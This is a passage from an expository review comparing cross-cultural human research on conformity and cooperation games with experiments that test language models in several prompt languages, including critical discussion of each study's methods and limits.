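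Toshio Yamagishi, Hirofumi Hashimoto and Joanna Schug proposed a different explanation in 2008. A person who takes the only green pen leaves none for the next person and may look selfish. In a society where a bad reputation is harmful and hard to repair, taking one of the common orange pens is sensible whenever the consequences are unclear. On this account, someone might prefer the green pen and still take an orange one.

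They tested this by asking Japanese and American participants to imagine several versions of the choice. When the story gave no further details, the Americans were more likely to choose the uncommon pen, as at the airport. But the two groups chose in much the same way when they imagined being the last to choose or buying the pen in a shop, two situations in which taking the rare pen deprives nobody. The result also fits the stronger concern with avoiding rejection that Hashimoto and Yamagishi found in Japan. The choices were imagined, however, and people may not predict their own behaviour well.

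The two accounts differ most clearly in what they predict when nobody is watching. If East Asians simply like common things, they should also choose the common pen when alone. If they are being cautious, their difference from Americans should shrink or disappear once they are sure nobody will see or mind. Being unobserved may not be enough to reduce the difference, because a cautious habit could persist until the person is confident it is unnecessary.

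Harry Triandis's theory of the self, which Bond and Smith discuss, also predicts that if collectivists have made the group's goals their own, their public and private answers should differ less than those of individualists. Yamagishi's account implies the opposite, at least for Japan.

Asch-type experiments have not settled whether privacy reduces conformity more in some cultures than in others. Bond and Smith expected less conformity when the group could not learn the participant's answer, but found no significant difference. Only 14 of the 133 experiments they analyzed kept the answer from the group, too few to test whether the effect varies by culture.

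### Turning Asch's task into text

To adapt Asch's task to language models, which don't sit in a row with other participants or have a reputation to protect, researchers first ask a model a question on its own. They then ask it again with the answers of several other "participants" written into the prompt, and count how often the model changes its answer. The other participants may be real models, but often they exist only as text in the prompt. Researchers call the change conformity, and I use the term here only for the change in answers.

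The other answers may also simply work as evidence about which answer is right.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, put 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions to 11 models from 2024 and earlier. Six other agents answered each question before the model did. In one set-up, all six gave the same wrong answer straight away. In another, they answered several earlier questions correctly and then gave a wrong answer. In a third, they answered the earlier questions wrongly and then gave the right answer. The table shows how often the largest model in each of five series gave a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly on its own.

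| Model | Others wrong at once | Others right earlier, wrong now | Others wrong earlier, right now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 40% | 28% | 66% |
| Llama 3 | 15% | 44% | 70% |
| Qwen2 | 29% | 31% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 38% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 | 10% | 15% | 43% |

Weng and colleagues call all three figures conformity rates, but the last column shows how often the models gave up a correct answer when the group agreed with it, apparently because the group had been wrong before. That is closer to the opposite of conformity, and more like the behaviour of Frager's students who went against the group. The rates also count any change from a right answer to a wrong one, including changes that would have happened if the researchers had just asked again.

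Larger models kept their correct answers more often. When the others gave a wrong answer at once, the smallest Qwen2 model got 95% of its previously correct questions wrong, compared with 29% for the largest. But on hard reasoning questions, it may be reasonable for a weak model to adopt the answer of six others over its own, so these results cannot separate informational from normative influence.

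Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tried to separate normative from informational conformity with a vote that had no right answer, on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. They gave the model a "private preference" for one fruit and told it that other people in the meeting preferred the other. The ballot was secret in one version, while in another everyone would see the model's name and vote. The others' opinions carried the same information in both versions, so Bito and colleagues treated any extra conformity in the named vote as normative.

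A study published in April 2026 tested six models, with four other people giving their opinions. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 and the larger of two Llama 3.1 models voted with the others more often when the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 changed little with the named ballot alone, but conformed much more when it was also told that the vote would count in a performance review. The smaller Llama model did not conform in the named vote, with or without the performance review. When told that the others had seen the room and noted its colours and lighting, every model except the smaller Llama conformed more.

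The comparison between named and secret ballots would help to distinguish taste from caution in people. Four of the models changed as Yamagishi's account predicts a cautious person would. But the models had nothing to lose, and their preference for a fruit was only a sentence in the prompt. They may have continued the story plausibly, since many texts describe people who go along with a group in public. Bito and colleagues also repeated each condition 120 times with little or no randomness for most of the models, so the repetitions add less evidence than 120 independent trials would.

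*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) reports the newest of these experiments, which used much stronger models. Between 13 and 19 October 2026, the researchers tested GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. They asked each model to fill in the blank in ten English sentences, 100 times per sentence, to measure how often it used each word. Then they asked it to choose from four words, first on its own and then after telling it that one, two, five or ten other participants had chosen the same less favoured word.

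One sentence described a student who could not shake a feeling of ____ when she saw trigonometry on her exam, and the options for the blank included "dread" and "anxiety". GPT-6 Sol never chose "anxiety" when it answered alone. It chose "anxiety" 22% of the time when one other participant had chosen it, 66% when two had, 96% when five had and 68% when ten had. It never chose "excitement" when the others did.

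All six models showed the same pattern. The table gives how much more often, on average, they chose the group's word when ten others had chosen it.

| The group's word | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One the model sometimes used on its own | 49 |
| One it never used, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 |
| One it never used, partly similar in meaning | 24 |
| One it never used, very different in meaning | 0 |

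Asch's students followed the group to plainly wrong answers, but these models almost never did. The models seem instead to take the group's answer as a hint when choosing between acceptable answers. Bond and Smith found in the American studies that people also conform more when the lines are harder to tell apart, though the models stop conforming much sooner as the right answer becomes clearer. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou liken the words a model never used to Asch's wrong lines, and therefore attribute their adoption to normative influence, though they say they do not claim that the models experience social pressure. The comparison is weak because "anxiety" is a good answer, whereas Asch's lines were wrong.

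The models differed considerably in how much they conformed. When ten others had chosen a word that a model sometimes used on its own, the model chose it more often, by an average that ranged from 33 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models also sometimes moved away from the group. One model chose "deserted" for a nearly empty gallery 43% of the time when alone, but only 2% of the time when five others had chosen it.

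### Group discussions in 16 languages

None of these three studies compared prompt languages, so they cannot show whether a model conforms more in Japanese than in English. The closest study, Fukui (2026), *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, compared simulated group discussions in 16 languages. It is not an Asch-type test, because the agents did not first answer alone and then face a group that disagreed. Tests of conformity across languages appear to be rare.

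Each simulation placed ten characters, all played by the same model, in a residential facility under an authority figure. Over 15 turns, events escalated from minor friction to sexual coercion and the punishment of anyone who resisted. Fukui varied how many characters were told to refuse harmful activities and protect vulnerable people. This safety instruction was always in English, whatever language the characters spoke.

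The main outcome was an index of what Fukui calls collective pathology. It rose with sexual content and with private thoughts, which the software detected by brackets or asterisks, and fell with protective language. In the first study, with Llama 3.3 70B, giving the safety instruction to all ten characters instead of none lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese.

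Two other measures are closer to harmony and conformity. About 89% of the protective statements in Japanese were appeals to the group, such as "let's support each other", compared with 41% in English. The Japanese share was the same with and without the safety instruction, so the instruction did not cause it. Fukui also measured the ratio of group words, such as "everyone" and "together", to words for individuals, such as names and "you". In Japanese, this ratio rose from 27 to 181 when all the characters had the instruction.

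The ratio is a poor measure of conformity. Japanese speakers routinely leave out words for "you", so Japanese text would score high even if no one agreed. When Fukui repeated the condition in a later study, the ratio was 310 instead of 181. An instruction to address people by name reduced it to 43, but 86% of the protective statements were still appeals to the group. That share is more informative, but without a human sample, it is unclear whether it reproduces or exaggerates a real difference between Japanese and English speakers.

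The extension to 16 languages, again with Llama 3.3 70B, did not produce a division between individualist and collectivist societies. When all the characters had the safety instruction, the index changed as follows:

| Direction | Languages |
|---|---|
| Higher | Dutch, Italian, French, Japanese, Arabic, Thai, Chinese, Korean |
| Lower | English, Russian, Turkish, Swedish, German, Polish, Spanish, Portuguese |

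The largest increases were in Dutch, Italian and French, whose main countries score high on individualism. English had the largest decrease, followed by Russian and Turkish, whose main countries score lower than Japan. Across all levels of the safety instruction, the index did not rise reliably in the first group as a whole. The difference between the two groups came entirely from the private thoughts, so it may partly reflect how the model uses brackets and asterisks in each language. A model translated the materials, and no native speakers checked the translations.

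Fukui then repeated the Japanese and English conditions with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B. In English, the index fell for both models, though not reliably for Qwen. Neither model showed the increase in Japanese, so that increase seems specific to Llama rather than a general effect of Japanese text. The safety instruction did not reliably increase protective language in the two new models, which makes their results harder to interpret.

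Fukui cites Markus and Kitayama's independent and interdependent selves as a reason to expect differences between languages. The study does not measure self-construal in the models' answers or in people, so this explanation remains possible but untested. The statistical comparisons use Hofstede's national scores instead. Individualism, the score closest to the theory, did not predict whether the index would rise or fall. Power distance, which measures how far people accept unequal authority, correlated moderately (0.47) with a second index that combined private thoughts with protective language, but with only 16 languages this could be due to chance.

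## Cooperation games played by people around the world

Cooperating with a group means giving something up for it. Economists measure cooperation with games in which the players' choices determine how much money everyone takes home. The players are usually strangers who never learn each other's names, so they have no friendship or reputation to protect.

### The four main games

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money, such as $10, and decides how much of it to give to another player, who has no say. A player who cares only about money gives nothing.

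In the ultimatum game, one player offers a split of the $10 and the other accepts or refuses it. If the other refuses, both get nothing. Someone who cares only about money would accept $1 rather than get nothing, so a selfish player who expects this will offer no more. People who offer half may be fair-minded, or they may fear a refusal. Researchers can separate these motives by having people also play the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse.

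In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to help each other. In one version, each player has 10 units of money and can give any amount to the other. The experimenters double whatever a player gives. If both give everything, each ends up with 20 units, and if both keep everything, each has 10. If only one gives everything, the giver ends up with nothing and the other with 30. Each player earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both give than if both keep.

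The public goods game extends this conflict to a group. Four players each receive 20 tokens and choose how many to put in a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally among all four players, including any who contributed nothing. Each contributed token therefore returns 0.4 tokens to every player. The table shows what happens if each player contributes either everything or nothing.

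| Players contributing 20 | Pot | Pot × 1.6 | Each player's share | A contributor ends with | A non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 128 | 32 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 60 | 96 | 24 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 40 | 64 | 16 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 20 | 32 | 8 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 20 |

Each player would earn 12 more tokens by keeping their 20 than by contributing them, because contributing 20 tokens returns only 8 to the contributor. But if everyone keeps their tokens, each player ends up with 20 instead of the 32 they would have if everyone contributed all their tokens.

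Some versions let players punish each other after seeing the contributions. Suppose each token spent on punishment takes three tokens from the person punished, and three players contributed everything while the fourth contributed nothing. The contributors have 24 tokens each and the free rider has 44. If each contributor spends two tokens punishing the free rider, they finish with 22 each and the free rider with 26, less than the 32 the free rider would have earned by contributing everything.

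### Offers in 15 small-scale societies

Until the late 1990s, nearly all the players were students in industrial countries, where offers in the ultimatum game average about 44% of the money. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported games from 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers in 12 countries. All the groups played the ultimatum game, and some also played the dictator or public goods game.

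Average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 26% of the stake among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. No society behaved as if people cared only about their own money. The Machiguenga came closest, since they made low offers and almost never refused them. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people sometimes refused offers of more than half. Accepting a large gift there can create an unwelcome obligation to repay it.

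Henrich and colleagues found more cooperation in societies where people bought and sold more in markets, and in societies where working together brought larger rewards. For example, whale hunting needs a large crew and clear rules for sharing the catch, while Machiguenga families get most of what they need by themselves. The least commercial societies did not make the highest offers, which is evidence against the idea that living in a close-knit community makes people generous towards everyone.

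With only 15 societies, one or two unusual groups could strongly influence the link with markets. People may also have treated the games as familiar situations. The Orma, herders in Kenya, compared the public goods game to *harambee*, the local practice of collecting money for projects such as schools. A high contribution may therefore reflect a rule for one kind of occasion more than a general willingness to cooperate.

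### Contributions and punishment in 16 cities

For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the public goods game, using the same numbers as the example. Each group of four played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. The students played on computers, did not know who was in their group, and never learned who had punished them. The table shows the average contribution out of 20 tokens in ten of the cities.

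| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

Without punishment, contributions fell over the ten rounds in almost every city, and students in individualist societies did not consistently contribute more or less than those in collectivist ones. Students in Melbourne contributed the least of all 16 groups, while those in Seoul and Chengdu contributed more than those in Nottingham but less than those in Boston. Average contributions varied about twice as much across cities when students could punish each other.

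Students in every city punished people who contributed less than they did, and to a fairly similar extent. But cities differed greatly in how much students punished people who contributed as much as they did or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was rarest in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and most common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. In some cities, students punished generous players as harshly as free riders. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (a correlation of −0.90).

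Revenge explains part of this behaviour. Students who had just been punished spent more on antisocial punishment in the next round, perhaps because they suspected that the generous players had punished them. Others may have resented people whose generosity made them look bad, or wanted to finish ahead of everyone else.

Antisocial punishment was stronger in countries with a weak rule of law and in countries where people more readily excused tax evasion or benefit fraud. It was also stronger in more collectivist countries, where Herrmann and colleagues suggest people may be more inclined to see strangers as outsiders. China fits this explanation poorly, because students in Chengdu showed less antisocial punishment than students in Zurich, Bonn or Copenhagen. The study had only about 70 students per city, so the general pattern is more reliable than the position of any one country.

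### The Global Preference Survey

Most of these games need a laboratory and several players at once, which makes them hard to run with a whole population. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) used survey questions instead. They tested many questions on participants in Germany who also played games for real money, and kept those that best predicted how the participants played. In 2012, the polling company Gallup surveyed about 80,000 people in representative samples from 76 countries, using 12 of these questions. Researchers have since given the same survey to language models.

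The survey covers patience and willingness to take risks, along with four qualities related to cooperation:

| Quality | What people answered | Variation between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | How much of an unexpected €1,000 they would donate, and how willing they are to give to good causes | 12.3% |
| Positive reciprocity | How valuable a present they would give a stranger who helped them when they were lost, and how willing they are to return a favour | 12.0% |
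| Trust | Whether they assume that other people have only the best intentions | 8.2% |
| Negative reciprocity | How willing they are to take revenge, and to punish unfair treatment of themselves or of others | 7.0% |

The last column gives the share of variation among individuals that comes from differences between country averages. The rest comes from differences between people in the same country. For altruism, the share is 12.3%, so the standard deviation of the country averages is √0.123 ≈ 0.35 times the standard deviation of individuals worldwide. The typical gap between two countries' averages is therefore small compared with the differences among people in the same country.

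These shares probably understate somewhat how much country matters. Some of the variation within a country comes from people answering carelessly or using the scale in their own way, and these errors largely cancel out in a national average. With about 1,000 people per country, Falk and colleagues could also detect small differences reliably. On altruism, 80% of country pairs differed significantly, even at a strict threshold.

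The regional averages do not differ consistently between individualist and collectivist parts of the world. The next table gives the averages in standard deviations above or below the world average.

| Region | Altruism | Positive reciprocity | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Canada, Australia | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Western Europe | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| South and East Asia | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
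| North Africa and Middle East | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| South America | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −0.15 | −0.34 | −0.33 |

People in the United States, Canada and Australia reported the most altruism, but people in South and East Asia reported more than Western Europeans. These measures rely on self-descriptions and imagined choices, so they share some of the weaknesses of self-construal scales. However, local standards have less room to affect answers to a question about a specific sum of money than they do to affect ratings.

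### Do interdependent cultures cooperate more?

The other players in most of these games are strangers, so the games test whether people's loyalty to their group extends to those outside it. People who put their group first therefore won't necessarily contribute more to a common pot.

In a study published in 1988, Toshio Yamagishi had Japanese and American students play a game much like the public goods game in groups of four strangers. In one version, they could also pay into a fund used to fine whoever had contributed the least. The Americans contributed more than the Japanese without the fund, but the difference largely disappeared when it was available. In a related experiment, where players could leave the group and keep what they earned alone, the Japanese students left more often, even when leaving cost them money.

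Yamagishi concluded that people in Japan cooperate in everyday life because others are watching and can punish those who do not. When an experimenter removes both, participants have little reason to expect a stranger to cooperate. He later explained the choice of the common pen in a similar way.

The results from the 16 cities support this only in part. The chance to punish raised contributions less in Seoul and Chengdu than in the English-speaking cities, but it should have raised them more if East Asians relied more on sanctions in general. However, none of the cities was in Japan, and Yamagishi's fund fined only the lowest contributor, so nobody could use it to take revenge on a generous player.

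Thirty years later, Yamagishi worked on a much larger study. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021), 18,411 people played the 10-unit version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each person made 12 decisions with different partners, some from their own country, some from another named country and some of unknown nationality. The money was imaginary in most countries, but some participants in Brazil, India and Poland played for real money, which did not reliably change how much they gave.

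| Nation | Average share of money given | Favouring compatriots (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | 49.5% | 0.15 |
| United States | 48.3% | 0.23 |
| Venezuela | 47.5% | 0.44 |
| Canada | 44.8% | 0.40 |
| South Korea | 41.5% | 0.28 |
| Germany | 39.9% | 0.20 |
| China | 35.8% | 0.38 |
| Japan | 33.8% | 0.16 |

Japanese participants gave the least of all 42 nations, which agrees with Yamagishi's earlier result. People gave more in nations where values were more individualist and where it was easier to form new relationships and leave old ones. The pattern has clear exceptions, such as Bolivia, where participants gave the most.

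People gave more to compatriots than to other partners in all 42 nations, and the difference was reliable in 39. The average effect was small (*d* = 0.22) and differed little between nations. Romano and colleagues found no more favouritism where courts were weak or family ties were strong, although several theories predict it. Japanese participants favoured their compatriots slightly less than American participants did, and Chinese and Canadian participants favoured theirs about equally. This does not rule out greater loyalty to the in-group in interdependent cultures, because an unknown compatriot is still a stranger, and a game with relatives or colleagues would test that loyalty better.

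Participants also learned that half of their decisions would appear on a public website under a nickname. This made them slightly more generous in both Japan and the United States (*d* = 0.07 in each). Being watched therefore did not matter more to Japanese participants, but a nickname gives people little reason to worry about their reputation.

In *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025) had over 50,000 people in 125 countries play an even simpler game. In the American version, each person chose between $100 and $70. If both members of a pair chose $70, the researchers would donate $400 to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% of people chose the smaller amount. The share was 28% in Egypt and over 90% in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan. Among the 87 countries with an individualism score, that score accounted for 40% of the variation in cooperation.

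Individualist countries also tend to be richer, and income per person accounted for about as much of the variation as individualism did. Andre and colleagues do not try to separate the two. The design may strengthen the link with income, because they adjusted the amounts for local prices but not local earnings, and giving up $30 is a greater sacrifice for someone who earns little. Some people who would have cooperated for another cause may also have refused because they care little about global warming.

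In *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, Spadaro, Graf and colleagues (2022) combined 1,506 studies of cooperation among strangers and tested 17 predictions about its causes, including institutions, religion, trust and collectivism. They found no significant differences between societies and no systematic link between cooperation and any cultural factor.

Andre and colleagues attribute this result to the studies themselves, which differed in group size, payment, punishment and much else. About 85% used students, and 80% had Western participants. Correcting for so many differences could hide real gaps between countries. But results from a single standard game may reflect people's reactions to that particular game. Egyptians cooperated less than anyone else in the global warming game but gave an average amount (41%) in the prisoner's dilemma run by Romano and colleagues. People in Taiwan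 were among the most cooperative in one game and only slightly above average in the other. Across the 42 nations in both studies, cooperation in the two games correlates at only about 0.3.

None of these studies supports the assumption that people in interdependent cultures cooperate more with strangers. The two largest studies that used one standard game found that they cooperate less, while the meta-analysis found no difference. None of the studies compared players' self-construal with their choices, so they test beliefs about collectivist countries more directly than they test the theory of the two selves.

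### Which differences to look for in models

The difference between the United States and Japan is the most useful for comparing two languages. It appeared in Yamagishi's experiments and again in the study of 42 nations. Americans gave 14.5 percentage points more than the Japanese, or about 1.5 of the 10 units. The standard deviation in a pilot study with 369 people was about 3.4 units, so the gap is a *d* of roughly 0.4. A model that gave everything in English and nothing in Japanese would greatly exaggerate the gap. Spadaro and colleagues' results are a reason for caution even about this difference, and a model that gave the same amount in both languages would not necessarily be wrong about people in general.

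Antisocial punishment varies much more between societies than contributions without punishment do, so researchers looking for this variation in models would have to let them play repeated rounds and punish each other. The evidence for it comes mainly from students in 16 cities. Ultimatum offers also vary widely across small-scale societies, but this is of little use for comparing prompt languages because models have seen very little text in languages such as Machiguenga.

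Other human results are useful for checking models because they barely vary between countries. If a model favoured compatriots strongly when answering as a Chinese person and not at all when answering as an American, its answers would show a cultural difference that Romano and colleagues did not find. Altruism and trust do differ modestly between countries, but answers that varied only by country would miss about nine tenths of the human variation.

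A model may also match how people expect each other to behave instead of how they actually behave. In *Homo cooperans* (2026), Falk, Boneva, Andre and Chopra analysed the choices of 101,123 people in the global warming game. According to the University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate — and underestimate others’ willingness to cooperate* (2026), the respondents expected only 47% of their compatriots to cooperate, and people underestimated each other in 124 of the 125 countries. Germans expected 48% of their compatriots to cooperate, but 86% did. If people's writing reflects this pessimism, a model trained on it could portray people of every nationality as too selfish.

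Prompt language is a poor guide to how people play. Romano and colleagues ran the game entirely in English in nine nations, where the average share given ranged from 36.8% in Singapore to 48.3% in the United States. That spread is almost three quarters of the range across all 42 nations. A model answering in English could resemble Singaporeans, Kenyans or Americans, so researchers need to decide which population to compare it with before they judge its answers.

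## Cooperation games played by models in different languages

Researchers can have language models play the same cooperation games as people by writing the rules into a prompt. They can change the prompt's language while keeping the payoffs fixed. Two of the main comparisons between languages use FAIRGAME, a software framework that Alessio Buscemi and colleagues published in 2025. A researcher lists the payoffs, models, personas and number of rounds in one file and supplies a prompt template for each language, with blanks for the details. In every round, the software fills in the blanks, adds the record of earlier moves, sends the prompt to each player and reads the choice from the reply.

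Using translated templates keeps the numbers identical in every language, but how closely the surrounding sentences match depends on the translators. A mistake in one template also passes into every later study that reuses it.

### Five models in five languages

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) made the largest of these comparisons in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, which the journal *Interface Focus* has accepted. They collected the game data around August 2026 from Grok 4.20, Qwen3 235B and three small, cheap models (GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite).

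Two copies of the same model played a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. The prompt described a criminal interrogation in which each player chose Option A or Option B and received a penalty, so lower numbers were better. The table shows a player's own penalty in one round.

| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | 6 | 0 |
| Player chooses B | 10 | 2 |

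Option B is the cooperative choice because two players who both choose it get 2 each instead of 6. But each player does better with Option A, whatever the other does.

Han and colleagues multiplied all four penalties by ten different numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000. This should change nothing. Suppose a player thinks the other will choose B with probability *p*. The expected penalties are:

Option A: 6(1 − *p*)

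Option B: 10(1 − *p*) + 2*p*

Option B's expected penalty is therefore higher than Option A's by 4 − 2*p*, which is always at least 2. If every penalty is 100 times larger, the difference is 100(4 − 2*p*), and Option A is still better. The prediction holds only for a player who cares only about the penalties. A player who also cared about loyalty to a partner in crime could reasonably change its choice as the penalties grow, because the interrogation story stays the same.

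Each player also received a one-line persona in the language of the prompt, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The study covers five models, five languages, ten payoff scales and four persona pairings, with ten repetitions of each combination, for a total of 10,000 games. The next table gives the percentage of cooperative choices, averaged over the ten payoff scales from the published results.

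| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 43 | 24 | 57 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80 | 66 | 57 | 55 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 71 | 73 | 76 | 71 | 84 |
| Qwen3 235B | 46 | 37 | 47 | 46 | 42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 80 | 84 | 60 | 59 |
| Average | 62 | 60 | 57 | 58 | 55 |

The averages differ by only 8 points, but language has large effects on individual models, in different directions. Claude cooperated more than twice as often in Chinese as in Vietnamese, while Grok cooperated most in Vietnamese. When Han and colleagues divided up the variation between all the combinations of model, language and scale, language by itself accounted for 1.5%, and the combination of model and language accounted for 17%.

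Changing the payoff scale, which should have had no effect, changed cooperation about as much as changing the language did. Across the five models, the gap between a model's highest and lowest cooperation rates averaged 25 percentage points between payoff scales and 23 between languages. Grok cooperated 27% of the time at the smallest scale and 91% when the penalties were doubled.

The scale of the penalties also affects in which language the model cooperates most. Gemini cooperated most in English (94%) when penalties were multiplied by 0.01. When they were multiplied by 5, it cooperated least in English (53%) and most in Arabic (92%). A study that used only one of these scales could have reported its result as a general difference between English and Arabic.

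### Comparing the languages with human societies

Han and colleagues did not compare the models with human players. The closest human evidence is the prisoner's dilemma that Romano and colleagues ran in 42 nations, where people gave 48% of their money in the United States, 41% in Egypt and 36% in China. None of the five models' results followed that order across English, Arabic and Chinese. Claude's results followed the reverse order, although its English and Arabic results were almost equal.

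Grok's gap between English and Chinese (13 points) is almost the same as the human gap between the United States and China. This is probably a coincidence, since GPT's gap was 25 points, Claude's was 16 points in the opposite direction, and Gemini and Qwen had almost none. The games also differed in important ways, since people played each partner once and could give any part of their money, while the models made a yes-or-no choice ten times with the same partner. English could just as well be matched with Singapore, where people gave 37%, and the human gap with China would then almost disappear.

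Cooperation rates are also weak evidence about self-construal. Markus and Kitayama's theory predicts that interdependent people pay close attention to others, so a more direct test would be how strongly a player responds to its partner's last move. In all five models, the next choice depended more on the model's own previous move than on its partner's. Qwen was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated. Han and colleagues report these results for all languages combined, so the results do not show whether models respond to their partners more in Chinese than in English.

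### Penalties with an instruction to maximise rewards

Han and colleagues decline to attribute the language differences to culture, because the templates differ in meaning from one language to another. The Chinese and Arabic versions describe the four outcomes as penalties, as the other versions do, but instruct the player to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues knew about the error and kept it to match the published FAIRGAME templates exactly. They treat the five versions as different prompts rather than as translations of one prompt.

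The error could have a large effect. If a player treats the numbers as rewards and tries to maximize them, Option B becomes the selfish choice, because 10 is better than 6 and 2 is better than 0. The study would then count selfish choices as cooperation. This might have raised Claude's measured cooperation in Chinese or Gemini's in Arabic, although GPT and Grok cooperated less in these two languages than in English. The contradiction may also have confused the models.

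The error does not affect the comparison of payoff scales within a language, since the wording was the same at every scale. It also does not appear in the English, French and Vietnamese templates, so it cannot explain the large differences between these three languages. Other aspects of the wording could. For example, the persona line describes half the players as cooperative, which in an interrogation could mean helping one's partner or helping the police. If the Vietnamese wording suggests helping the police more or less strongly than the English does, the models' choices would differ for a reason unrelated to how Vietnamese and English speakers cooperate.

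### A public goods game in English and Vietnamese

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, December 2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, compared how models played a public goods game in English and Vietnamese. The researchers extended FAIRGAME to groups of three and tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. In each of ten rounds, every player chose whether to put 10 units into a common pot. The software multiplied the pot by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divided it equally among the players. A player who contributed therefore got back only 3.7, 6.7 or 9.7 units from their own 10.

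Contributions began at roughly 40% to 60% in both English and Vietnamese, but fell faster and further in Vietnamese. Models with a selfish persona contributed at most about 2% of the time in either language, while those with a cooperative persona contributed more in English, by up to 29 percentage points. GPT-4o showed the widest gap, but Mistral Large behaved almost identically in the two languages, so the paper's conclusion that English produced much more cooperation in all three models is too strong. The contribution curves also average only six to ten runs per model.

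Huynh and colleagues suggest that English prompts might call up ideas of fairness and reciprocity more strongly. They ran no matching experiment with people, so they cannot tell whether the gap resembles a human one. The public goods experiments by Herrmann and colleagues in 16 cities do not provide that comparison, because none of the cities was in Vietnam. Contributions also differed widely among the three English-speaking cities, so it is unclear which human level the English answers should match.

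The same paper shows how easily a cultural explanation can fit opposite results. Huynh and colleagues also trained a program to label prisoner's dilemma games by the strategy they most resembled, such as always cooperating, always defecting, or tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. According to the main text, models defected unconditionally most often in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese, and this may reflect cultural patterns in the training data. This contradicts the appendix, where the researchers report the most unconditional defection in English, which they attribute to individualist writing, and the most unconditional cooperation in Vietnamese, which they attribute to collectivist norms.

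Misunderstanding is another possible cause. When the penalties in the prisoner's dilemma were very small, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximise rather than minimise them in Vietnamese. The newer results give no reason to expect less cooperation in Vietnamese generally, since two of the five models that Han and colleagues tested cooperated more in Vietnamese than in any other language.

### A shared lake in Japanese

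GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, has five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the players privately decide how much to catch, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. Starting from a full lake, the fish recover fully if each player catches 10 tons, but none are left if each catches 20. A run lasts at most 12 months, and the lake collapses if fewer than 5 tons remain.

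In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (May 2025), Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues repeated the simulation and added a Japanese version. They expected Japanese instructions to make the players more cooperative, because Japanese culture emphasises the group. The table compares the results in the two languages.

| Model | Months survived, English | Months survived, Japanese | Average catch per player, English | Average catch per player, Japanese |
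|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 119.4 tons | 85.8 tons |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 11 | 71.3 tons | 87.4 tons |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 1 | 20.0 tons | 21.4 tons |

Curvo and colleagues concluded that Japanese instructions made no significant difference. The survival times support this, although DeepSeek-V3 had already reached the maximum in English and could not improve. GPT-4o caught more in Japanese than in English, while DeepSeek-V3 caught less. In Japanese, DeepSeek-V3 took about 7 tons a month per player when it could safely have taken 10, which could be restraint or a mistake in working out the limit. The published Japanese results have no margins of error and rest on very few runs.

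The researchers translated the instructions with DeepL, and a non-native Japanese speaker checked part of the text. They say that models trained mainly on Japanese would have been a better test, but they had no access to any.

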